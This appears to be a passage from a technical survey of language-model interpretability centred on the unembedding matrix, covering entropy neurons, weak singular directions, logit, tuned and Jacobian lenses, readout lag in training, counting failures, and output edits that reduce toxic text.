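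Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, gives the algebra for the ideal case. Let r be the hidden state before normalization and t the vector that the neuron adds. If Wt = 0, then, apart from constant factors,

W(r + t) / ‖r + t‖ = Wr / ‖r + t‖

The new logits are the old ones multiplied by ‖r‖/‖r + t‖, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. For example, suppose r has length 10 and t is perpendicular to it with length 7.5. Their sum has length 12.5, so the temperature rises by a factor of 1.25. A gap of 2 between two logits shrinks to 1.6, and the odds between those tokens fall from 7.4 to 5.0.

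To test this explanation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the loss changed, first with the normalization scale recomputed and then with it held at its original value. One minus the ratio of the second change to the first gives the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the scale. In GPT-2 Small, the two changes differed substantially for six entropy neurons but did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

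The share is about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The reason is unclear. One possible cause is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. GPT-2 Small has a real near-null space, as its singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768. Its entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the directions beyond that point.

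Lower confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is wrong. In one text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". Its strongest entropy neuron was active there and reduced the loss. The same neuron responds to repetition, where a model can become overly confident that the copying will continue. When the researchers repeated a random 100-token passage and kept the neuron from rising above its usual activation, entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

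### Confidence without normalization

The models without normalization provide a more direct test, because if entropy neurons work through a varying scale, they should stop working when the scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in the version without normalization. Fixing each neuron at its average activation increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the other version.

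That version was also overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034, compared with about 0.019 for the original (the paper prints 0.0019, which is outside the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020).

Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. Ordinary fine-tuning that kept normalization also weakened these neurons, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that other components contribute to the overconfidence. Removing normalization also removes the limit on how large the logits can become. Without normalization, GPT-2 XL had a median loss of 1.09 on the Pile, compared with 1.01 with it, but three texts with character sequences absent from the fine-tuning data raised its mean loss to 130.

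Confidence also depends on earlier layers. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) traced how calibration develops throughout a model's depth. The smallest singular directions are therefore one place where a model adjusts its confidence, and their importance varies by model family.

### Logit distance and prediction change

Attention sinks and entropy neurons affect predictions indirectly, through attention and the normalization scale. Xu held the scale fixed and tested whether the smallest singular directions also affect predictions directly through W. The tests covered ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

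Xu gave each model 128-token documents and had it predict the next token. Xu then replaced the part of the final hidden state in the bottom 5% of singular directions with its average over 512 other documents. This removes what is specific to the document in those directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces, rescaling each change to the same length as the change in the bottom 5%.

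Two formulas measure the result. Let Δzₜ be the change in token t's logit, after subtracting the average change over all tokens, and let p and p′ be the probabilities before and after. The logit distance is

D = Σₜ (Δzₜ)² = (1/V) Σₛ﹤ₜ (Δzₛ − Δzₜ)²

and the prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

K = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / p′ₜ) ≈ ½ Σₛ﹤ₜ pₛpₜ(Δzₛ − Δzₜ)²

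The approximation holds for small changes. Both sums contain the same squared difference for every pair of tokens, but D weights all pairs equally, while K weights each pair by the product of its two tokens' probabilities. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, almost every pair consists of two tokens with no real chance of being chosen, and these pairs dominate D but hardly affect K.

Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have probability 0.5, and a change raises one logit by ε and lowers the other by ε. Then D is 2ε² and K is about ε²/2. If the same change affects two tokens with probability 0.0001 each, D is still 2ε², but K is about 5,000 times smaller.

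For a small change along a single singular direction vᵢ, the ratio of the two measures is

K / D ≈ ½ Varₚ(aᵢ)

This is half the variance of the pattern aᵢ across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The singular value σᵢ cancels out, so we cannot infer from a small singular value how much the prediction changes for a given logit distance.

Xu's consequence spectrum is this ratio for each of the 20 bands, divided by the ratio for random changes. For most bands, the ratio is within about a factor of two of its value for random changes. It rises steeply over the last few bands and peaks at the bottom band in every model, reaching 12 to 38 times the value for random changes in one set of measurements.

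### Small changes that replace the top token

Changes in the bottom band moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as random changes of equal length, but they changed the prediction several times as much and replaced the most likely token more often.

| Result across the ten models | Bottom 5% of directions | Random directions, same length |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in which the top token changed | 25–48% | 10–29% |
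| Fall in next-token accuracy, in percentage points | 3–20 | at most 4 |

The damage is very uneven across documents. In the median document, the loss rose by almost the same amount as under random changes, with a difference between −0.13 and 0.02 depending on the model. The 10% of documents with the largest excess over random changes accounted for 63–115% of the total excess. This share can exceed 100% because the bottom band did less harm than random changes in many other documents.

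In nine of the ten models, replacing the top band's component raised the average loss at least as much as replacing the bottom band's, so the bottom band is not the most important part of the spectrum overall. However, replacing the bottom band's component raised the loss with a much smaller change in the logits.

Several checks make a technical artifact unlikely. The result held when Xu recomputed the normalization scale after each change, so it does not depend on the mechanism that entropy neurons use. Prediction change and loss also stayed above the random baseline when Xu excluded the 16 most extreme coordinates of the hidden state, where rogue dimensions would be. Xu repeated the test on code, with shorter contexts and on two instruction-tuned models, for a total of 56 combinations. Only Qwen3-8B on very short code fragments did not show the larger effect at equal length. None of the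 tests used contexts longer than 128 tokens or the chat format in which people normally use instruction-tuned models.

### Why likely tokens differ along weak directions

The difference between the logits of two tokens depends only on the difference between their rows in W. Xu measured how much of the squared length of this row difference lies in the bottom band. For a random direction, the expected share is 5%. For the two most likely tokens in a document, the average share was several times as large. The extra loss appeared only in groups of documents where this share exceeded 5%.

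Most of this pattern is a property of common tokens in general. Xu drew pairs of tokens in proportion to how often the model predicts them, regardless of context. The bottom band's share of the difference between them was 7.2 to 10.8 times its share for two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For the two leading candidates in a given document, the share was 1.29 to 1.59 times its value for the pairs drawn by prediction frequency.

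A direction can have a small singular value even though the model uses it constantly, because singular values count every token equally and most tokens are rare. For example, a direction that separates a few hundred common words from one another but leaves tens of thousands of rare tokens close together will have a small singular value.

Theoretical work suggests how training might produce this arrangement. In simplified models, gradient descent pushes possible and impossible continuations apart without limit, while the odds among the possible ones settle at finite values. Directions that separate possible from impossible continuations would then acquire large singular values, and directions that set the odds among possible continuations would have small ones. Xu's data fit the second half of this account but do not establish the first, and no one has yet tracked the process during the training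 of a real language model.

Xu also transplanted the band's content between documents to test whether it carries the choice between two candidate tokens. For each recipient document, Xu chose a donor whose top token was the recipient's second choice and copied the donor's bottom-band component into the recipient. In nine models, this closed a median of 15–54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds for the recipient's top two tokens, beyond what random replacements achieved. The result for Qwen3-8B was 13%, with an interval that included zero. Randomly chosen donors had no such selective effect, but they usually gave almost no probability to either of the recipient's top two tokens.

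This seems to conflict with Cancedda's swap, in which exchanging dark components between texts did little special harm. The likely explanation is that the band's role changes with depth. Cancedda's conclusion concerns its role inside the network, where it mainly supports the sink. By the last layers the sink vector is gone, and Cancedda found that deleting the band there raises the loss more than deleting random directions.

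The effect also depends on the prediction being concentrated on a few tokens. At temperature 0.5, bottom-band changes altered the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random ones. At temperature 8, they altered it only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much, about the same ratio as for the logit distance, because K then weights all tokens almost equally.

### Truncating W

Low-rank compression saves memory by deleting directions from a matrix. It usually deletes those with the smallest singular values, because this gives the closest approximation to the original weights. Xu tested this method on W by removing 5, 10 or 20% of its directions and adding a constant to the logits to preserve the average contribution of the deleted part.

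Removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions, in every model and at every removal level. When 20% of the directions were removed, the difference was between 0.11 and 1.24. Xu then ranked the same singular directions by how much removing each one was expected to change the model's predictions, estimated on the 512 calibration documents. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% increased the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than removing random directions did. The sets removed under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27%.

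A method that ignores token probabilities did even better in most models. It adapts SVD-LLM, a compression technique that chooses the subspace whose removal changes the logits least on real hidden states. The choice depends on both how far those states extend along each direction and how strongly W amplifies it. At 20% truncation, between 47% and 63% of what the method removed lay in the four bottom bands, so much of that region is expendable, but not all of it. Retraining the models after truncation might have repaired some of the damage, but Xu did not do this.

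### The conflict with HARP

*HARP* (Hu, Tu et al., 2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about deleting the bottom 5% of directions. It divides the hidden state into a "semantic" part, which determines the output, and a "reasoning" part, which supposedly records intermediate computation that W filters out. In theory, the reasoning part consists of the directions that W maps to zero. Trained models have few such directions, so *HARP* uses the 5% with the smallest singular values instead.

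The researchers mainly wanted to detect false answers, so they trained a small network to recognize them from the hidden state's component in the bottom 5% of singular directions. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B rated a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one 92.9% of the time. On another set of questions, it did so 89.4% of the time using the bottom directions and 59.5% using randomly chosen singular directions.

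These results are good evidence that the bottom directions contain information related to correctness, but they do not show that this information records reasoning. Signals of the model's confidence, or of two answers being almost equally likely, could also help predict errors.

To justify the division, Hu and colleagues deleted the bottom directions before computing the logits and reported that the tokens the model had generated by greedy decoding kept their top rankings. Xu reports that Joshi and colleagues similarly found little change in task accuracy after removing the smallest 5–15% of singular values.

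Xu repeated the deletion in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the HARP study, using the same unfolded and uncentred version of W. The deletion changed the prediction 4.3 times as much as random deletions of the same length did. The original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after the random deletions.

In two Qwen3 models, the HARP deletion pushed the original top token much further down the ranking than random deletions did, even though it left that token in first place slightly more often. The token's median rank fell to 3,434 in the smaller model and 37,732 in the larger one, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random deletions. It stayed first in 15–16% of documents after the HARP deletion and in 5–13% after random ones. The HARP deletion was a very large change, because the deleted subspace contained 47% of the squared length of the average state in the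 smaller model and 69% in the larger one.

The two studies used different text and different scoring. Hu and colleagues tested question-answering prompts, while Xu used ordinary web text. Xu found that changing the bottom band increased loss most where the original prediction was most confident, which does not support the idea that short factual answers are safer from such changes because the model is sure of them. Running both methods on the same prompts would show whether the difference comes from the text. Until then, HARP's result is best read as applying to its own prompts, not as evidence that the bottom 5% can be deleted safely in general.

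Hu and colleagues also asked a model for the capital of Epsilon, a place they had made up, and it named a city. After they removed eight bottom directions from the hidden state at layer 1, it replied only that the capital was probably where the government was located. They present this as a possible way to reduce false answers, but the example is a single question, and removing 64 directions at the same layer made the model invent another city.

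### What a small singular value guarantees

If an edit moves the final hidden state by a distance s along direction vᵢ, with the normalization scale fixed, no logit can change by more than σᵢs. This bound is useful only if σᵢs is small. In Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states extend so far along the bottom directions that replacing their component there with its average moves the logits slightly more than doing the same along random directions. The squared distance is 1.19 times as large. Even a small change in the logits can reverse a close choice, as removing the weak direction did in the four-token example.

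The guarantee also doesn't cover indirect effects. In GPT-2 Small, a change confined to the near-null directions barely affects the logits while the scale is fixed, but it can raise or lower the model's confidence once the scale is recomputed. An edit at an earlier layer can disrupt attention before the state reaches W. Some editing methods treat a small or null change to a representation as protection against side effects. Xu argues that this protection is weakest along the bottom directions, but doesn't test those methods.

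The singular value is therefore a poor guide to which directions someone can safely edit or remove, even if it identifies where information has little effect on the output. A better test is to run the edited model with normalization recomputed and measure how much its predictions change on each document. Looking only at the median document would have missed nearly all the extra loss that Xu found.

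## The logit lens and what the readout fails to express

The unembedding matrix W normally multiplies only the final hidden state. But hidden states have d numbers at every layer, so anyone can multiply an earlier one by W and see which tokens get the highest logits. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named it the logit lens. Researchers use it and its refinements to trace how predictions form across layers. Comparisons with probes show that a hidden state can contain a lot of information that W doesn't turn into the corresponding token.

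### Applying W to an earlier layer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state at one layer and one position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to it.
3. Multiply the result by W.
4. List the tokens with the highest logits, or apply the softmax to get probabilities.

The original post omitted the learned weights γ from step 2, but later versions include them. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a series of predictions for the same position.

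nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million". The final prediction was a comma, and the real text continued with "billion". After "an aut", the guess "oreceptor" later gave way to the correct "oregressive". The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's eventual choice usually ranked high.

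The lens works because each layer adds an update to a running sum. If rₖ is the hidden state after layer k, before normalization, then in a model with n layers

rₙ = rₖ + Fₖ₊₁ + Fₖ₊₂ + … + Fₙ

where each F is one layer's update. The model's logits are W norm(rₙ), and the logit lens computes W norm(rₖ), which amounts to setting all remaining updates to zero. The result resembles the final prediction if those updates are small or mostly reinforce the tokens that are already ahead.

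A model doesn't have to work this way. As nostalgebraist points out, it could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same predictions, but the lens would then show noise. Two things discourage such rotations. Each layer adds to the sum, so leaving the existing content in place is easy to learn. Training also usually penalizes large squared weights, which favors many small changes over one big one. The squares of ten changes of size 0.1 add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for a single change of size 1.

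In the toy model, a change of coordinates between layers can change the lens's ranking. The final hidden state is (1, 0.2), which makes cup and glass the leading candidates. Suppose an earlier layer stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.2, 1). Ignoring normalization, the lens then gives cup a logit of 0.9, zebra 0.1 and glass −0.1. The earlier state contains all the information needed to rank glass second, but W gives zebra a higher logit.

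### Where the lens goes wrong

Such changes of coordinates occur in trained models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares the spread of hidden states at different layers of Pythia-12B. Two rogue dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the spread still changes gradually with depth, and often sharply at the last layer.

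On one sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

The lens also favors some tokens regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the model's average final predictions. In most layers, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits. One possible cause of the lens's bias is that later layers add a similar vector in every context, and the lens leaves that vector out.

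Weak singular directions pose a different problem for the logit lens, which scales a component along one of them by that direction's small singular value in W. A probe can give the same component as much weight as the task requires. For example, a list of top tokens would not reveal the attention sink that Cancedda's spectral filters located in the smallest singular directions.

Some information has no token to represent it. W has one row per token, so a concept whose name spans several tokens can appear only as a fragment, and a grammatical property may not appear by name. The lens also reads only one position at a time. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". At the end of the repeated phrase, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last layers. But the model must have kept a record of the word somewhere,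 and the lens showed signs of that record at the position where "plasma" first occurred.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the drift by training a translator for each layer:

TunedLens(rₖ) = W norm(Aₖrₖ + bₖ)

The d × d matrix Aₖ converts the layer's coordinates into those W uses, and the vector bₖ represents the average of the missing updates. In the toy example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would turn (0.2, 1) back into (1, 0.2).

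Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts Aₖ and bₖ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training does little to teach the translator facts that the model hasn't learned. The translator is also fairly small. For Llama-3.1-8B, each Aₖ would have about 17 million weights, while separate output matrices for the layers would have 525 million each.

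The tuned lens removed most of the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and made intermediate predictions more accurate in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. The directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output. Translators trained on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the coordinates very little.

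The tuned lens's translator is limited to a linear map and a constant. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that both the logit lens and the tuned lens underestimate an attention head's contribution if the head's output aligns with the answer only after a later feed-forward layer processes it.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can also miss the intermediate results that lead to that output.

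### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a lens that measures how changing a hidden state would affect later ones. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, whereas most of this research uses open-weight models.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

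Jₖ = average of ∂rₙ(t′) / ∂rₖ(t)

over 1,000 texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. The lens then computes W norm(Jₖrₖ). If Jₖ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging over many texts shows which tokens a hidden state tends to promote in general, and including later positions can reveal a concept that the model isn't about to name immediately.

One test prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it showed only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from early signals, so it gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward and ranked "Mars" lower.

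The Jacobian lens was the best at recovering known intermediate concepts in all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. It was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network, as expected, since it isn't optimized for this. Its results were mostly noise in the first third of the network. The tuned lens predicted better there, but almost entirely because of its constant bₖ, which is the same for every text.

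Interventions support the claim that Jacobian directions take part in the computation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country's direction for another's, the model's answers to questions about countries changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. But swapping one number's direction for another's at the same strength produced the matching answer in none of 48 trials.

Different lenses can give very different readouts of the same hidden state. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model followed an instruction to think of a sport without naming it. At one middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. According to *U-Space* (2026), a newer variant called the R-Lens gives cleaner results in early layers by limiting the errors that build up in the derivatives.

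Gurnee and colleagues also extended the method to longer words. Their template lens averages the hidden states just before a word across many passages, subtracts the average for other words, and multiplies by an inverse covariance matrix, much like the whitening of W's rows. In a test scenario involving blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". But researchers have to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer.

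### How the fitting text changes the result

The tuned and Jacobian lenses depend on the texts used to fit them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He et al.) fitted lenses that differed only in the language of those texts, then applied them to identical hidden states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language did so for at most 10% of prompts at that layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and German Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens for up to 87% of prompts.

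Researchers have used lens results to study whether multilingual models reason in English. If the text used to fit the lens can determine the language of the top token, an English top token doesn't show that the model's computation was in English.

The sparse dictionaries described earlier make such results easier to compare by splitting a lens score into contributions from shared features. For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens gave "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The feature contributions to this difference summed to 20.43, leaving an error of −0.06, and the largest came from features for software defects.

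Translations of a word have different rows in W but can share features. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens from the English and German lenses had the same leading feature for 81% of prompts. The two lenses' outputs therefore shared much of their content even when the tokens differed. This doesn't identify a language of thought, because the features come from W and describe only how W groups tokens.

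### Decoding a fixed state with another W

The matrix used by the logit lens is itself a product of training. If an answer becomes visible partway through training, either the hidden states or W may have changed. In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues separate the two. For a token with row w and a final hidden state h, the change in its logit between two checkpoints is

Δz = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

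The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in W, and the third from both changing together. A readout swap isolates the second term by decoding the same hidden state with W from a different checkpoint. In the toy model, exchanging the rows for cup and glass would make glass the top token without changing the hidden state.

For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the final hidden state of Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps gives "is" a higher logit than "are" under that checkpoint's W. Under the W from the end of training, the same hidden state gives the correct "are" the higher logit. Over a set of similar sentences, replacing that checkpoint's W with the final one raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

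This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two checkpoints may use coordinates that differ by a rotation. Rotating the hidden states and W together leaves a model's predictions unchanged. After He and colleagues rotated the final W to match the earlier one as closely as possible, its accuracy on the early hidden states was only 56.6%. But this alignment may undo real learning if that learning involved a rotation. The example shows that the choice of W can reverse an answer, but not that the final W is inherently better at decoding early states.

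General text prediction provides better evidence of a lag. He et al. used the W from step 1,000 to decode Pythia-1B's hidden states from steps 256 and 512 on Wikipedia text in nine languages. This lowered the average loss by 1.50 for step 256 and 0.15 for step 512. In every language, a W from another intermediate checkpoint worked better than the original one, even after alignment.

### When W learns later than the hidden states

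He et al. call information available if a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and expressed if the model's own W gives the correct token a higher logit than a chosen wrong one. By training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural. But accuracy at choosing the matching verb was still at chance, even when the model's W was replaced with the best W from any other intermediate checkpoint. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so the information came from the hidden states.

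Pythia's W changes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of training, and the gap appears around the start of that period. In 20 of the 21 dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia checkpoints, the largest change came in the same period. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between 1% and 3% of the first training stage, but it didn't stand out clearly from chance variation.

Three training runs of a 31-million-parameter model tested whether W's learning speed affects the gap. The runs used the same starting weights and data, and differed only in the learning rate for W.

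| Learning rate for W, relative to normal | Step at which the median feature of W was strongest | Step by which expression caught up with availability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Here, the probe and the model both had to predict how common the next token would be. The early gap was larger when W learned more slowly. In the slowest run, the W from step 512 decoded the hidden states from step 256 better than the W from step 256 did, lowering the loss by 0.91 even after alignment. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own W decoded its hidden states best.

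Halving the learning-rate warmup in a fourth run didn't change when the features of W peaked. The final losses of all four runs were within 0.06 of one another, so faster learning in W made the predictions appear earlier without making the finished model much better.

Each setting was run only once. W made up about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the lag may be smaller in larger models. Still, researchers who use a model's output to date when a skill appears may partly be measuring when W learned to express it. After this early period, expression caught up on several of the tasks tested.

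### Counting and the digit rows

Counting may be an example of a gap that remains after training. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine et al., 2026) reports that models compute single-digit counts correctly and that a probe can decode them up to the last layer. But W's rows for the digits are perpendicular to the directions that encode the count, so the count does not affect which digit the model chooses. A low-rank update to W, about 0.001% of the parameters, improved counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

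Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found a similar geometry in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The cosines between the count directions and the digit rows were at most 0.032 in absolute value, no larger than expected by chance. Garcia then tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B, one to W, which had mixed results, and one to the attention layers.

| Change to the model | Accuracy when choosing among nine digits | Accuracy when generating text freely |
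|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retraining the nine digit rows of W | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Low-rank update to attention weights | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Garcia attributes part of the failure in free generation to the digit rows being shorter than most other rows, which puts digits at a disadvantage against the rest of the vocabulary. But the retrained rows reached 60.3% when the model chose a single next token from the whole vocabulary, so row length can't be the full explanation.

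The attention repair also casts doubt on whether perpendicular directions cause the failure. After the repair, the model could answer even though the count direction at layer 2 was still almost perpendicular to the digit rows, with an average cosine of 0.007. Garcia's probes decoded the count from the positions of the counted words, whereas W produces the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The original model may therefore have failed to move the count to the end of the prompt in a usable form. At the last layer, the repair raised the correct digit's median rank from about 55,000 to 1 over three runs, though in one run it reached only 838.

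*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven other models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe at the answer position still recovered the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. For lists of 11 items, after the first digit "1", Qwen2.5-32B gave the incorrect second digit "2" a probability of 0.885 and the correct "1" a probability of 0.111. The logit lens showed the correct digit in the middle layers before later layers overwrote it.

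This failure isn't simply a matter of W being unable to express the count. Ait Hou and colleagues caution that their probe's success doesn't prove that W uses the same directions as the probe. They also didn't find a clean fix. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward layer corrected 84 of Qwen2.5-32B's answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

Some errors also reflect a less precise internal count. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the average hidden states for neighboring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that, beyond the range in which a model counts reliably, none of the internal locations tested held the exact count. Changing W alone can't recover a distinction that the hidden state no longer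 contains.

### Interpreting a blank lens

A token visible through the lens is evidence that the hidden state contains related information. Its absence is not evidence against this, because the hidden state may encode the information in different coordinates, along a direction that W amplifies weakly, or in a form that doesn't correspond to any single token.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can use a property of a text even when the Jacobian lens doesn't rank the word for that property highly. Past-tense sentences raised the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The researchers had removed the 25 strongest Jacobian directions from the probe, so it detected tense mainly through other parts of the hidden state. In a separate test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, although "past" never appeared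 among the lens's top ten tokens. The word did appear there when they asked about the tense explicitly.

Tokens that the lens ranks highly also need checking, because a lens may favor the same tokens in every context or reflect the texts used to fit it. One check is to apply the lens to similar texts that lack the information in question. If the token ranks just as high there, its rank is weak evidence about the original hidden state. Researchers can then change the hidden state along the token's direction to test whether the model uses that direction to produce its answer.

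A probe can test for information that the lens misses, but it needs controls for what it could learn from the labels or the prompt's wording. A linear probe can also miss information stored in a more complicated form. These limits matter when using a lens to check whether a model has forgotten a fact, because the fact may still be recoverable from a hidden state even if it doesn't appear in the lens's top tokens.

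## Changing behavior by editing output directions

The logit lens multiplies hidden states by W to read them. Researchers also use this multiplication to change what a model writes. They weaken, remove or reverse a few directions of the final hidden state, which shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary at once. These edits take almost no compute to run and need little or no training. Their published effects range from almost nothing to large drops in toxic text and unneeded tool calls, often with some damage to other behavior.

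### The algebra of an output edit

Suppose someone has chosen r perpendicular directions of length one. Let V be the d by r matrix with these directions as its columns, and let P = VVᵀ. Multiplying a hidden state by P keeps only the part that lies along the chosen directions. The edited logits are

z′ = W(I − αP)h

where I is the identity matrix and α is the strength of the edit. An α of 0.5 halves the part of h along the chosen directions, 1 removes it, and 2 reverses it. Larger values reverse and enlarge it.

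Applying (I − αP) to either the final hidden state h or the unembedding matrix W gives the same logits, W(I − αP)h. If it is applied to W, the change to the matrix has rank at most r. In practice, a program can change the hidden state at selected positions only, while an overwritten matrix affects every position.

The change in the logits is

Δz = −α(WV)(Vᵀh)

Each column of WV is a fixed pattern of logit changes. The r numbers in Vᵀh set the size and sign of each pattern in the current context. The HeadEdit method, developed by He and colleagues, uses this formula and computes WV once, then stores it. They measured no slowdown in text generation.

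Adding a fixed vector b to the hidden state h changes the logits from Wh to Wh + Wb, so each token's logit shifts by the same amount in every context.

If the chosen directions are singular directions of W, the edit multiplies their singular values by 1 − α and leaves the rest of the decomposition unchanged. Researchers can compute these directions from the weights alone, but they may not correspond to a behavior such as refusing a request. Researchers can instead learn directions from examples of the behavior, or use the rows of W for tokens they want to make rarer or more common.

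### Starting from chosen tokens

Removing the direction of a token's row to suppress that token can also suppress other tokens whose rows share much of that direction. In the toy model, removing the direction of cup's row from the hidden state (1, 0.2) lowers the probability of cup from 0.54 to 0.25 and of glass from 0.44 to 0.26, while zebra and quark rise to about a quarter each. Blocking cup after W has computed the logits would instead raise glass to 0.96.

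Banned-word filters work in this second way, and they miss toxic text that contains no listed word. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter on GPT-2 with 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. The filter reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5% to 46.9%.

Geva and colleagues then tried promoting harmless words. They multiplied the output vectors of feed-forward neurons by W, picked ten vectors by hand that promoted words like "safe" and "thank", and kept those neurons strongly active. The picking took less than five minutes. This reduced the share to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors selected by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%, so the choice of vectors mattered a great deal. The method uses W to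 find the neurons, but they can be in any layer, so it is not purely an output edit. Geva and colleagues caution that it changes how strongly the model's information shows in its predictions, not the information itself.

### Learning the edit from labeled text

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, learned a change to all the rows of W at once. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each row w with

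w′ = (I + εM)w

where M is a learned d by d matrix and ε sets the strength. This has the same effect as multiplying the final hidden state by I + εMᵀ. To reduce toxicity, they trained M so that a positive ε made non-toxic text more likely and a negative ε made toxic text more likely. For GPT-2 Large, M has about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of the model's size.

LM-Steer was tested on 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 Small, it lowered the average score of the most toxic continuation from 0.527 to 0.296 but raised perplexity from 25.45 to 36.87. Human raters, who compared single continuations from LM-Steer and unedited GPT-2, noticed less of a difference. They judged LM-Steer's continuation less toxic in 24.5% of cases, more toxic in 19.0%, and equally toxic in the rest.

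Han and colleagues also trained a simpler alternative that adds a fixed offset to each token's logit, regardless of context. In GPT-2 Large, it lowered the toxicity score to 0.270, close to LM-Steer's 0.249, and its text had lower perplexity (18.28 against 28.26). Making certain words rarer in every context therefore seems to be enough to achieve much of the reduction in toxicity.

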